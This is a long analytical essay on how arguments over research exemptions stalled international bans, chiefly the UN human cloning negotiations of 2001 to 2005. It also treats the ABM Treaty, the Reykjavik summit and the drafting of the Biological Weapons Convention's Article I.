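# How disputes over research exemptions stall international technology bans

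## What a research exemption is and how treaties draw one

A research exemption is a rule or omission in a ban that leaves research on the banned thing lawful. Negotiators of most international technology bans have to decide whether to include one. Governments that want to ban a weapon or a medical practice seldom want to end all research on it, but that research may also teach people how to make or do what is banned. Diplomats have argued about this in talks on cloning, biological weapons and missile defence, and the issue has come up again in proposals to limit the most capable AI systems.

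A dispute over research kept governments from agreeing on a worldwide treaty against human cloning. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a ban on reproductive cloning, which means creating a cloned human embryo in order to bring about a birth. When the General Assembly's legal committee debated the proposal in October 2002, every speaker firmly opposed the practice, according to a United Nations press record that cites Peter Tomka of Slovakia, who chaired the talks. But the delegates disagreed about scope, the set of activities that a treaty covers. One group wanted to ban reproductive cloning at once and leave research cloning, the creation of a cloned embryo for study or to obtain stem cells, for later. Another group, which included the United States, Spain and Costa Rica, wanted a single ban on both. A European protocol of 1998 already prohibited reproductive cloning, but no worldwide treaty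 followed. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a declaration without legal force instead. The Associated Press reported in *U.N. Divided* (2005) that governments never resolved the question of cloning for research in four years of talks.

### The stages of a technology

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the standard guide to measuring research spending, distinguishes three kinds of research and development. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes, or to improve old ones. A chemist who studies how a class of polymers forms is doing basic research. If she then tunes one reaction to get a plastic of a given strength, she is doing applied research. When she scales the reaction up beyond the laboratory bench,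 she is doing experimental development.

Testing, production, deployment and use come after that. Deployment means putting a technology to use outside the setting where people develop and test it. A weapon is deployed when it reaches the armed forces, and "use" then means only firing it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes arms control as restricting the development, testing, production, deployment or use of weapons. Research is not on that list, and many treaties do not mention it either.

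A ban can begin at any of these points, and the earlier it begins, the less research it permits. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, so a state could lawfully develop, build and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 begins earlier, at development. The wider of the two cloning proposals would have begun earlier still, at the making of an embryo in a laboratory.

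The OECD warns that its three categories are not a sequence, that basic research can lead straight to a product, and that the same staff in the same unit sometimes do all three kinds of work. It gives the example of a fighter-bomber that has already flown as a pre-production aircraft, but whose makers may need up to ten more airframes to fit it into a wider air-defence system. Some of that work is still experimental development and some is routine preparation for production, and the OECD leaves the cut-off to "engineering judgement". If trials then reveal a fault, part of the project becomes research again. Misclassifying such a project does little harm in statistics but is more serious under a treaty, where the same judgement decides whether a government has broken its commitments.

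### Four ways to draw the line

Negotiators have limited permitted research in four ways: by stage, by purpose, by quantity and place, and by a list of forbidden experiments or results.

A line by stage permits work up to a certain step and forbids it afterwards. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against each other's nuclear missiles, had more than one such line. The US State Department (1972) explained, when it sent the text to the president, that neither country could develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. They could develop and test fixed defences on land, but each could deploy them in only two areas. None of these prohibitions covered research, so the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* lists it among the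 things the treaty permitted.

A practical reason to leave research out of the ABM Treaty's ban was that neither country could have checked whether the other was complying. They monitored each other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, which can photograph a launcher or follow a flight test but cannot see into a laboratory. The dispute that did arise was over development and testing. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) recounts how Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, announced on television in October 1985 that the treaty allowed the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts. That reading would have given more room to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme for a shield against missiles. Congress and the NATO allies objected. Eight days later Secretary of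 State George Shultz called the new reading fully justified but said that the programme would keep to the old one. Both camps agreed that laboratory research was lawful but disagreed about how much else the treaty allowed.

A purpose test makes the same material or work lawful or unlawful depending on what it is for. The Biological Weapons Convention, whose text is in the National Academies' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, lets a party keep a dangerous microbe for a vaccine but not for a weapon. Under the narrower cloning proposal, two identical embryos would likewise have had a different legal status depending on whether someone meant to implant them. A purpose test directly addresses what people are worried about. Its weakness is that inspectors have to infer intentions, which is harder than counting flasks.

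Limits on quantity and place avoid that problem by giving inspectors something to count. Under the ABM Treaty, each country could keep no more than 15 launchers for development and testing, and only at agreed test ranges, so a test launcher anywhere else was clearly a violation. In 1972 the agreed ranges were White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific for the United States, and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan for the Soviet Union.

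The remaining method is to name the experiments or results that are banned. The ABM Treaty did this too, barring the parties from testing ordinary air-defence missiles "in an ABM mode", that is, against long-range ballistic missiles in flight. The wider cloning proposal would have banned a result, any cloned human embryo, whatever its purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft AI treaty of 2025, would have officials sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited kinds. A list is clear when it is written but becomes outdated as technology changes. The ABM negotiators anticipated this and agreed to hold further talks if anyone created defences based on "other physical principles". McFarlane's new reading of the treaty concerned systems of that kind.

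The ABM Treaty therefore combined three of the four methods, and such combinations are normal. In the cloning dispute, one side proposed a line by purpose and the other a line by result, so they disagreed over how to treat cloned embryos meant for research.

### Two errors

A ban that covers too much loses the benefits of the research it forbids and deters states from signing. In the 2003 cloning debate, one delegate hoped that the research might help with organ transplants and with replacing brain cells in Alzheimer's disease, according to a United Nations summary record. A year earlier, Jonathan Huston of Liechtenstein had said that many countries would find it impossible to sign a convention with so sweeping a scope. A state that doesn't join a treaty isn't bound by any of it, including the parts it would have accepted. For this reason, another delegate argued in 2004, according to a further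 United Nations record, insisting on a total ban would lead to research without any supervision.

An exemption can also be so broad that people can lawfully build most of what the treaty was meant to prevent. Sichan Siv of the United States told the committee in 2002 that a ban on reproductive cloning alone would be hard to enforce where laboratories were free to clone embryos for other purposes. His allies added that both kinds of cloning use the same technique. Once a laboratory has a cloned embryo, the only step left is to implant it, which happens in a private clinic.

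Moving the line earlier makes a loophole less likely but overreach more likely. Good inspection can ease the choice, since an exemption is less risky if outsiders can see what goes on under it. Which error is worse depends on the technology. A loophole matters much more when the last step from research to the banned thing is short and easy to hide, as with an embryo, than when that step needs a hundred launchers in the open. Christian Much of Germany told the committee that an all-out approach that led to nothing would be worse than either error, because it would serve only the irresponsible researchers and fraudulent doctors whom everybody wanted to stop.

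### How a treaty gets made

Disputes about research can arise at several points in treaty-making, often before there is a text. The official chronology of the cloning talks, the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, shows the usual order. In December 2001 the General Assembly set up a committee to consider a negotiating mandate, which sets the kind of treaty negotiators will write. Negotiations were to open only once the Assembly had adopted that mandate, which it never did. Both sides fought over the mandate as if it were the treaty, because a mandate to ban "reproductive cloning" would already have decided that research cloning was outside the treaty, or at least had to wait.

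If negotiators produce a text, they still have to adopt it. Many bodies do so by consensus, without a vote, which lets a determined minority block the text. A vote removes the block, but the majority cannot force the states that voted against it to join, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. According to a United Nations record, one delegate in 2004 preferred a convention that most states would ratify to "a symbolic victory lacking any genuine effect".

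Negotiators can also settle for a declaration, which records an opinion, instead of a convention, which creates legal duties for its parties. The cloning committee did this in November 2004, avoiding a divisive vote, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Text Calls for Further Discussions on Human Cloning*. The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and ethics, reported that the idea won broad support largely because a non-binding text could leave the disputed point vague. A binding text would have had to settle on a definition of the embryo.

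The last step is ratification, in which each government formally accepts the signed treaty, in many countries after a vote in the legislature. The Biological Weapons Convention needed 22 ratifications, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. During such a gap, parliaments, companies and scientists who took no part in the talks can raise the research question again.

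### What counts as a stall, and what else might cause one

A negotiation stalls when it produces no treaty, a non-binding text, a treaty without verification (the means by which parties check that others obey), or a treaty only after a long delay. The cloning talks ended in a non-binding text. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention can take a complaint to the UN Security Council but have no inspectors to send. They also promised in that convention to seek "early agreement" on chemical weapons, but the chemical weapons treaty did not open for signature until 1993, two decades later. Some of these outcomes are much worse than others, since an unverified treaty still outlaws something and a delayed treaty may be better than an earlier one would have been.

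It is hard to show that a dispute over research stalled an agreement, even when the evidence seems clear. On 12 October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev held their last session at Reykjavik. According to the Soviet record, published in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, they discussed removing all nuclear weapons within ten years. Reagan offered to stay in the ABM Treaty for that period while continuing the research, development and testing it allowed. Gorbachev asked whether he had left out the word "laboratory" on purpose, and Reagan said that he had. Gorbachev wanted research on SDI, the planned American missile shield, confined to laboratories, because tests in space would leave the United States ready to deploy the shield just as the Soviet missiles were gone. He said he would sign "in two minutes" if Reagan agreed. Reagan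 replied that research sometimes has to leave the laboratory and complained of losing a historic agreement over one word, and the session ended without an agreement.

The transcript contains many other reasons for the failure, although on its face this is about as clear a case as history offers of a dispute over research blocking a ban. Reagan said that critics at home would accuse him of giving SDI away, and Gorbachev expected to be called a fool in Moscow. Reagan accused the Soviet Union of already violating the ABM Treaty. Earlier in the session, the two men had trouble establishing which missiles they were proposing to abolish. A deal on the word "laboratory" would quite possibly have collapsed within weeks over something else.

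Four rival explanations recur: secrecy, distrust, financial interest and domestic politics. On secrecy, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. If they are right, a treaty can fail over inspections regardless of its research clause. On distrust, Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that technical terms matter only once both sides are open to a deal. Financial interest came up in the cloning debate, where Costa Rica's delegate suspected that drug companies' hopes of profit lay behind the support for medical cloning. Domestic politics can hinder or help arms control. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, which summarises a 2026 book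 by Vaynman, the book argues that political uncertainty at home can make arms control possible.

The case that a dispute over research stalled a ban is strongest where the parties had agreed on nearly everything else, the record shows them arguing about research, and the talks progressed once someone removed the research question. It is weaker where a treaty with a generous exemption went through without trouble, as the ABM Treaty did in 1972, or where the dispute over research only reflected a deeper disagreement. For example, Costa Rica's government opposed research cloning because it held that human life begins at conception, so no wording of an exemption could have met its objection.

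## The UN cloning talks: an agreed ban tied to a disputed one

France and Germany opened the cloning talks in August 2001 by asking the General Assembly to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning. They were reacting to Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who had announced that he planned to clone a baby. According to Arsanjani (2006), in *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, Antinori had helped a 63-year-old woman have a child in 1994, so governments had some reason to take him seriously. Fifty states co-sponsored the resolution that set up the cloning committee in December 2001.

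Germany kept the proposal narrow for tactical reasons. Its legal adviser, Christian Much, was interviewed for *UN Begins Considering “Clone and Kill” Convention* by C-Fam, which campaigned against all human cloning. He told the group he was "as concerned as you are" about cloning for research. But he expected a debate on a total ban to take many years, and he wanted to stop the attempts at reproductive cloning first.

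The research question came up anyway, in the first week of talks. Wurst (2002), reporting from New York in *Cloning* that February, wrote that delegates broadly agreed on banning cloned babies but split sharply over research. Ten of the 50 co-sponsors later turned against the narrow approach, among them Italy, Spain, Portugal, Nigeria and Uganda. They had probably signed a resolution against cloned babies without thinking much about what it left out, and objected once other delegations pointed out the omission. Ten governments are unlikely to have changed their minds about embryos in so short a time.

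### The step-by-step offer

Spain argued against a narrow ban in a memorandum included in the report of the committee's working group, the United Nations' *International convention against the reproductive cloning of human beings* (2002). It said that both kinds of cloning offend the same human dignity, so a law against only one of them would have no legal basis. Like the United States, it doubted that anyone could enforce a narrow ban while research cloning stayed legal. It also feared that people would read such a ban as "a tacit acceptance of the form of cloning which is not prohibited", which would help those who wanted national parliaments to permit research cloning expressly.

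France and Germany offered governments with such worries what they called a step-by-step approach. Negotiators would draft the narrow treaty first, if possible by the end of 2003. The Assembly would promise in advance to "favourably consider any proposal to launch negotiations on a further legal instrument" covering other kinds of cloning. The World Health Organization and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, would begin preparing for that second negotiation at once. Until the first treaty was in force, the Assembly would urge every state to ban reproductive cloning at home and to control the other kinds by regulation, a moratorium or a ban. To answer Spain's point, the treaty would state that its prohibition "does not imply the authorization of other forms of cloning of human beings".

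This offer lost support on both sides. The United Kingdom, which wanted to keep research cloning legal, tried to weaken the promise of a second negotiation so that the Assembly would only "carefully consider, as a priority, proposals for the most appropriate international approach". China wanted the disclaimer to deny "endorsement" of other cloning instead of "authorization", presumably so that nobody could argue that research cloning now lacked permission. States that wanted a full ban found the offer too weak even before these changes, because a promise to consider proposals did not guarantee a second treaty. The Holy See, a UN observer, proposed a text that described all human cloning as "in essence reproductive" and dropped the two-step plan.

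Delegates suggested other compromises. One was a treaty whose provisions on research cloning each state could accept or decline. Another combined a permanent ban on reproductive cloning with a ban of up to five years on research cloning, to give the science time to develop. Neither won enough support. As Katie Mantell reported for SciDev.Net, the United States, Spain and the Philippines led a group of over 30 countries that would not back the narrow ban, and in November 2002 the committee postponed the matter for a year.

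### Rival drafts and a majority of one

In April 2003, Costa Rica sent the Secretary-General a complete draft convention against all forms of human cloning. That autumn, 45 states, including the United States, sponsored a resolution for a full ban. Belgium and 13 other states, including the United Kingdom, China and Japan, sponsored a rival resolution. France and Germany sponsored neither.

Belgium's text went further than the original Franco-German idea, which would have kept research cloning lawful by leaving it out of the treaty. According to a United Nations press release, Belgium's text would have required parties to ban reproductive cloning and to control other forms of human cloning through legislation or a moratorium. A state could still have allowed research cloning, but only with controls. Costa Rica's full ban also had a research exemption. The United Nations' *Some Delegates Favour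 Convention Imposing Total Ban* (2004) summarises the 2004 version, which would have let scientists keep using cloning techniques to make DNA, tissues, organs, plants, animals and any cells except human embryos.

The committee never voted on either text. On 6 November 2003 Iran, speaking for the Organization of the Islamic Conference, moved to postpone the debate for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. In the country-by-country results listed in the United Nations chronology, all 14 sponsors of the Belgian text voted to postpone, and none of the 45 sponsors of the other text did. Belgium's side evidently expected to lose a vote on substance and preferred delay. A month later the Assembly shortened the postponement to one year.

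When the debate resumed in October 2004, the sides had hardened their positions. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 11th meeting* (2005) gives the fullest account. Sir Emyr Jones Parry said that the United Kingdom would neither help to negotiate a treaty banning both kinds of cloning nor sign one, and that research cloning would remain legal there. Belgium's delegate complained that the world would already have had a convention if it had followed the Franco-German path. Singapore's delegate blamed a group of states with an "all-or-nothing attitude". China made one late concession, dropping its objection to regulating research cloning in the same treaty, but this wasn't enough for the other side, which wanted research cloning banned rather than regulated.

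### The declaration of 2005

In November 2004 Italy proposed the declaration that let the committee avoid another vote on the rival treaties. Italy had joined direct negotiations between Costa Rica and Belgium when they got stuck. According to Costa Rica's delegate, Italy largely used Belgium's language but made a "small but clever change", replacing "being" with "life". The change mattered because almost everyone can agree that a living human embryo is a form of human life, while the delegates had disagreed for three years about whether it is a human being.

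A working group met for three days in February 2005 to finish the text but failed to agree. Its chairman, Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco, withdrew his compromise draft, and Honduras reintroduced it as its own. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 28th meeting* (2005) recounts the voting on the afternoon of 18 February. Belgium proposed three amendments. The first would restore a sentence in the preamble, taken from a 1997 UNESCO declaration, that condemned reproductive cloning by name. The second would delete a paragraph on protecting human life in the life sciences generally. The third would give reproductive cloning a sentence of its own in the body of the text.

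| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postpone the debate (committee, 6 November 2003) | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| Condemn reproductive cloning in the preamble (committee, 18 February 2005) | 59 | 47 | 41 |
| Delete the paragraph on protecting human life (same day) | 48 | 57 | 42 |
| Ban reproductive cloning in a separate sentence (same day) | 52 | 55 | 42 |
| Declaration as a whole (same day) | 71 | 35 | 43 |
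| Declaration as a whole (General Assembly, 8 March 2005) | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The Assembly's figures come from the UN's record. Another 36 of the 191 members were absent, according to The Washington Times (2005). Seven delegations, including Russia's and Nigeria's, later told the Secretariat that they had meant to vote in favour. Their votes would have raised support for the declaration to 91 states, still fewer than half of the membership.

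In the main paragraph, the Assembly called on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with the protection of human life. If "inasmuch as" means "since", all human cloning would offend human dignity and states should ban all of it. The phrase can also mean "to the extent that", in which case states should ban only the forms that offend human dignity and may decide for themselves which ones do.

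The United States and Russia both voted for the declaration in committee, but they interpreted it differently that same day. The American delegate said that it called for laws against all forms of human cloning. The Russian delegate said that under it, states would prohibit reproductive cloning and allow research cloning within a suitable legal framework. China's delegate complained that the Chinese version mistranslated "inasmuch as", and later explained that China had voted against the declaration because others could take its vague wording as a ban on research cloning. The United Kingdom, France and Sweden gave much the same reason for voting against it.

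Belgium's third amendment would have limited the ambiguity to research cloning. It would have required states to prohibit reproductive cloning outright and other forms "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity". The amendment failed by three votes, so the main paragraph has no separate ban on reproductive cloning, the one practice everybody had wanted to outlaw since 2001. Only the preamble condemns it by name.

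Norway prohibited both kinds of cloning at home but still voted against the declaration. Its delegate, Mr Løvald, said that his government would have joined a consensus but saw no merit in a non-binding declaration that the committee adopted by a vote. A divided vote undermines the main value of a declaration, which is to show that governments agree. Norway had abstained on all three Belgian amendments, which suggests that it did not feel strongly about the wording on research. Canada also banned all human cloning and voted against the declaration, because it thought that the text strayed into reproductive rights. The 35 votes against in committee therefore overstate how many governments wanted research cloning for themselves.

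### Why consensus left no treaty

The deadlock is easier to follow if each camp's preferences are compared across three possible outcomes: a full ban on both kinds of cloning, a narrow ban on reproductive cloning, and no treaty.

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban or nothing (Costa Rica, the United States) | Full ban | No treaty | Narrow ban |
| Keep research legal (the United Kingdom, Singapore) | Narrow ban | No treaty | Full ban |
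| Step by step (Germany in 2002) | Full ban | Narrow ban | No treaty |

These rankings are inferences from what the governments said and did. The United Kingdom announced that it would stay out of a full ban, so it plainly ranked that last. The United States and its allies refused the narrow mandate when it was offered in 2002. Their supporters outside government agreed. On the eve of one decisive meeting, C-Fam's *UN to Reach Final Decision on Human Cloning/Vote Expected Tomorrow* reported as good news that the Franco-German plan was certain to fail, whatever the delegates decided. Much's interview suggests the third ranking. The rankings simplify what governments wanted. The Islamic states, for example, seemed to care more about reaching a consensus than about its content.

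Under a consensus rule, each camp can block any treaty it considers worse than no treaty. The research camp blocks the full ban, and the full-ban camp blocks the narrow one. The result is no treaty, even though no camp ranks that outcome first and the third camp ranks it last.

Voting would have produced a different result. If the camps were equal in size, the full ban would beat both the narrow ban and no treaty by two to one. This helps to explain why Belgium's side voted to postpone in 2003 and Costa Rica's side wanted to go ahead. But the United Kingdom, and probably China, Japan and South Korea, would have stayed out of a full ban adopted that way, since all four defended research cloning. It would have bound mostly countries where nobody was cloning embryos.

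Either of the first two camps could have broken the deadlock by changing its mind. If the research camp had preferred a full ban to no ban at all, the full ban would have passed. Its refusal is easy to understand, because a full ban would have outlawed work it valued. British members of parliament had backed research cloning by three to one in a free vote. The full-ban camp's refusal needs more explanation, because a narrow treaty would have banned only what that camp also wanted to ban.

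### Was no treaty better than a narrow one?

The risk that clinics would implant embryos meant for research is a good reason to prefer a full ban to a narrow one, but it doesn't justify having no treaty at all. Without a treaty, laboratories can still make these embryos, and no state has a treaty duty to punish anyone who implants one. The United Kingdom also argued that a law could ban reproductive cloning while allowing cloning for research. Its researchers needed a licence for any work on embryos and could not keep an embryo for study beyond 14 days.

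Spain's point about tacit acceptance is a stronger justification for the refusal. If banning one kind of cloning makes the other seem acceptable, a government that regards an embryo as a human being could conclude that a narrow treaty would do more harm than no treaty. Such a government would also notice that if the law banned implanting cloned embryos but not making them, the embryos could lawfully only be stored or destroyed. C-Fam's phrase "clone and kill" refers to this.

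France and Germany replied that their text disclaimed any authorisation of research cloning. The reply is legally convincing, because a treaty that forbids one act doesn't normally permit another, and this one would have had a clause to make that clear. They added that every country would remain free to restrict all cloning by national law. There was also a precedent in the General Assembly's 1998 endorsement of UNESCO's declaration, which gave reproductive cloning as its example of a practice contrary to human dignity and did not mention research cloning. Spain and Italy still felt free to oppose research cloning afterwards.

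The reply is weaker politically. A minister who wants to legalise research cloning can cite a worldwide treaty that left it out, and few listeners will look up the disclaimer. The research camp also took symbolic effects seriously. The United Kingdom voted against a non-binding declaration because people "might" interpret an ambiguous sentence in it as a ban on all cloning. By the same logic, Costa Rica could reasonably worry about how people would interpret a binding treaty that left out research cloning.

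The full-ban states also had a bargaining reason to hold out. Everyone wanted a ban on reproductive cloning, so refusing to agree to it alone was their best means of getting research cloning banned too. Once the narrow treaty existed, pressure for a second one would have faded. Britain's attempt to weaken the promise of further talks suggests that they were right to fear this.

Holding out was a defensible gamble for the full-ban camp in November 2003, when 79 states had voted to go ahead, but it was much harder to defend a year later. The United Kingdom had said it would not sign a full ban, and the Belgian text now required every party to ban research cloning, suspend it or control it strictly. For a government that objected to research cloning, this was better than having no treaty. By refusing it, the full-ban camp gave up a modest restriction on research in exchange for a declaration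 that several of the countries concerned immediately said they would ignore.

### Other explanations

The most obvious rival explanation is that the dispute over the research exemption was only part of an older one over abortion. Delegates who opposed research cloning talked about embryos in the terms of the abortion debate. The American delegate called the declaration a step towards "a culture of life", a phrase that American opponents of abortion often used. Arsanjani, who worked in the UN's legal office, presents the talks as an example of what happens to international lawmaking "when negotiations lose a secular tone".

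That explains a good deal about Costa Rica and the Holy See, whose objection no exemption could have met, but less about how other states lined up. France had banned research cloning at home in August 2004, but two months later it co-sponsored Belgium's text because it saw no universal agreement on banning all human cloning. Germany had proposed the narrow ban while sharing C-Fam's worries about research, and it later voted for the declaration. These governments were deciding what a worldwide treaty could achieve, separately from their views on embryos.

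American policy also mattered. The Bush administration openly backed the full ban in 2002 and 2003, then worked for the declaration behind the scenes, The Washington Times reported. According to Arsanjani, the American position was a Republican one, and stem cells had become an election issue, which made it harder for the United States to soften its stance. Delay also kept open the chance that a new president would change course. Bush won re-election in early November 2004, and Italy's declaration appeared later that month, which fits her account.

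A different American policy might well have saved the narrow treaty, since much of the full-ban coalition's influence came from Washington. But the United States had no veto in the committee, and more than 60 states sponsored the full-ban resolution in 2004. Individual governments' positions were also only loosely tied to Washington's. Spain led the full-ban group with the United States in 2002 but later changed sides, which did not end the deadlock. After a socialist government took office in 2004 and relaxed Spain's rules on stem cells, the country stopped sponsoring the full ban, abstained in committee in February 2005 and voted against the declaration in March.

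Another explanation is that states without biotechnology were limiting those with it. Many sponsors of the full ban were small or poor countries, including Nauru, Vanuatu, Haiti and Eritrea, and few of them had any cloning research to lose. Costa Rica's text encouraged governments to spend money on the health problems of developing countries instead of on cloning research. Supporters also feared that laboratories would buy eggs from poor women, a real risk that would especially affect those states. Belgium countered that a treaty was of little use without the states that did the research.

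The voting record only partly supports this explanation. The United States was a leader in biomedical research, and some of its companies and universities held many stem-cell patents, but it wanted the full ban. Cuba, Namibia and Cambodia, which had little stake in cloning research, voted with the research camp to postpone in 2003. Many supporters of the full ban had little scientific capacity, so it would have restricted little of their research. But a narrow ban would have restricted just as little, so differences in capacity don't explain why they would refuse one.

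The dispute over research therefore stalled the treaty, although it would have been far easier to settle if embryos had not been involved. UNESCO in 1997 and the Council of Europe in 1998 had both adopted texts against reproductive cloning. By 2001 the only large obstacle to a similar UN treaty was how to treat research, and disagreement about the embryo made compromise on that almost impossible. A ban that governments can negotiate by degree, such as a limit on quantities, might not run into the same trouble.

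### What happened afterwards

Research cloning continued where it was already legal. Ten days before the committee's vote, the British regulator had licensed Ian Wilmut, who led the team that cloned Dolly the sheep, to clone human embryos for research on motor neurone disease. The United Kingdom, Belgium and Japan said after the vote that the declaration would not change their policies.

Research cloning disappointed its defenders for some years. In 2004 South Korean researchers under Hwang Woo-suk announced that they had obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. According to Arsanjani, the news made American scientists afraid of falling behind. Hwang's results were fraudulent, and the journal *Science* retracted his papers in January 2006. No one verifiably derived stem cells from cloned human embryos until Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon did so in 2013.

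By then many laboratories had lost interest in the method. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University reported turning ordinary mouse cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 Yamanaka's group and another in Wisconsin did the same with human cells. The new technique needed neither eggs nor embryos. Costa Rica and Spain had been partly right that alternatives would come, though they had hoped adult stem cells would provide them. The 2002 proposal for a five-year ban on research cloning looks better in hindsight, because a ban adopted in 2003 would have expired in 2008, just after the alternative arrived.

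National laws have partly substituted for a treaty. Several dozen countries now prohibit reproductive cloning, though the exact number depends on whether one includes guidelines and laws that cover cloning only indirectly. The United States campaigned for a worldwide ban on all human cloning but never passed a federal one. The House of Representatives approved a bill in 2001 and another in 2003, but the Senate did not. Congress has only withheld federal money from research that creates embryos. Some American states have their own bans.

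UNESCO returned to the subject in 2008, when a working group of its International Bioethics Committee considered a binding convention against reproductive cloning alone. The group thought that unclear international law was unhelpful to countries that had not yet legislated. Member states resisted a new convention, and none was adopted. The proposal's narrower scope did not revive the political will of 2001, perhaps because the threat seemed less urgent by then.

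Nobody has verified the birth of a cloned human. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced one in December 2002 but never allowed independent scientists to test the child's DNA. Antinori produced no evidence of a cloned baby either. Cloning has become technically easier since then, and in 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported the birth of two cloned macaque monkeys. The method is still inefficient and dangerous, which probably deters doctors at least as much as the law does.

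The lack of a treaty has therefore done less harm than France and Germany feared. The harm is clearest in countries without a law of their own. The Franco-German outline covered penalties, jurisdiction and monitoring, so a state that joined would have had to make reproductive cloning a crime and could not have been a haven for doctors from countries that banned it. No worldwide treaty imposes that duty now. The governments most opposed to research cloning also lost something, because Belgium's text would have required every party that allowed it to control it strictly.

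## The Biological Weapons Convention: research left out, and laboratories left unchecked

The cloning delegates argued about research for four years and produced no treaty. Three decades earlier, negotiators left the word "research" out of the Biological Weapons Convention and had a treaty less than two and a half years after the first draft. But the argument returned once the convention existed. Governments have accused each other of passing off weapons work as defence, and in 2001 doubts that inspectors could tell the two apart helped end a plan for inspections. The convention is in force but has no verification system, so it is a milder case of stalling than the cloning talks.

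### What Article I bans

Article I commits each party never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" germs or toxins unless their type and amount can be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Its second paragraph bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes. The word "research" does not appear in the treaty.

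Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov, a professor of international law who introduced the convention for the UN's legal library in 2021, calls this a test of type, quantity and purpose. A hospital may keep a vial of anthrax to check a diagnostic kit, but it could not justify a tonne, whatever its stated aims. Research seldom needs much material, so the limit on quantity rarely restricts it, and the legality of an experiment usually depends on its purpose.

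The exception for peaceful purposes covers only the germs and toxins, not the weapons, so a germ bomb seems to be illegal even if its owner wants it only for testing gas masks. But the paragraph on weapons applies to those "designed" for hostile use, and a bomb built for tests arguably is not. American officials later had to choose between these readings.

The negotiators added the word "protective" late, between the draft of 5 August 1971, which CBW Events' *BWC Negotiations Chronology* reproduces, and the final version of 28 September. They made the permission for defensive work explicit without saying how far it went.

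### The clause that disappeared

In a working paper of August 1968, Britain proposed banning research aimed at producing biological weapons and giving civil health authorities access to any research that might arouse suspicion. Such work would also be open to international investigation and public scrutiny, as far as national security and commercial secrets allowed. The United States cited the same two concerns when it rejected inspections in 2001.

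Fred Mulley, a British minister, presented a full draft treaty in Geneva on 10 July 1969. According to the text in CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), the draft would have obliged parties "not to conduct, assist or permit research aimed at production" of the banned agents and equipment. Britain had already dropped the access for health authorities. A government that suspected forbidden research could only complain to the Security Council and ask for an investigation.

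The British draft banned this research but did not mention development. The final treaty does the reverse. Work on a weapon usually counts as development once it goes beyond general study, so the two texts differ less than their wording suggests. But the final treaty leaves out earlier work, when scientists are still finding out whether something could become a weapon.

The clause appeared in the British drafts of both 1969 and 1970, according to the historian Nicholas Sims, who is quoted in the University of Bradford's lecture notes *Development of the BTWC* (2024). It was missing from the identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted on 5 August 1971. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* (2004), the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg attributes the omission to the American and Soviet drafters but gives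 no reason for it.

The Americans had a possible motive. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the American programme to defence. But his written decision, which Leitenberg quotes, still allowed "research into the offensive aspects" of germs where defence required it. A ban on research "aimed at production" would not have outlawed this work, but it would have given other governments grounds to question its purpose.

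But the United States had publicly supported the British draft while the clause was still in it. Nixon's decision associated the country with that draft, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. In 1970 the American ambassador, James Leonard, repeated that support in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty. Either the U.S. government could accept the clause or it expected to have it removed in negotiations.

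Another likely explanation is that nobody with influence cared enough about the research clause to keep it. Soviet proposals since 1969 had used the phrase "development, production and stockpiling", which appears in the final treaty's title. The two superpowers probably started from the Soviet wording and so dropped much of what was unique to the British draft. Britain also lost an explicit ban on using biological weapons and an automatic investigation when a state complained of an attack. Its ambassador, Henry Hainworth, protested in Geneva about the loss of the ban on use. In November 1971 the MP Greville Janner asked ministers to try to restore both provisions, but his questions did not mention research (Hansard, 1971).

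### How much the silence helped

The talks moved fast after the Soviet Union agreed on 30 March 1971 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The superpowers had a common text four months later, and in December the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 110 votes to none, with France abstaining. Leaving research out saved time, because negotiators didn't have to define it, distinguish it from development or decide who could visit a laboratory.

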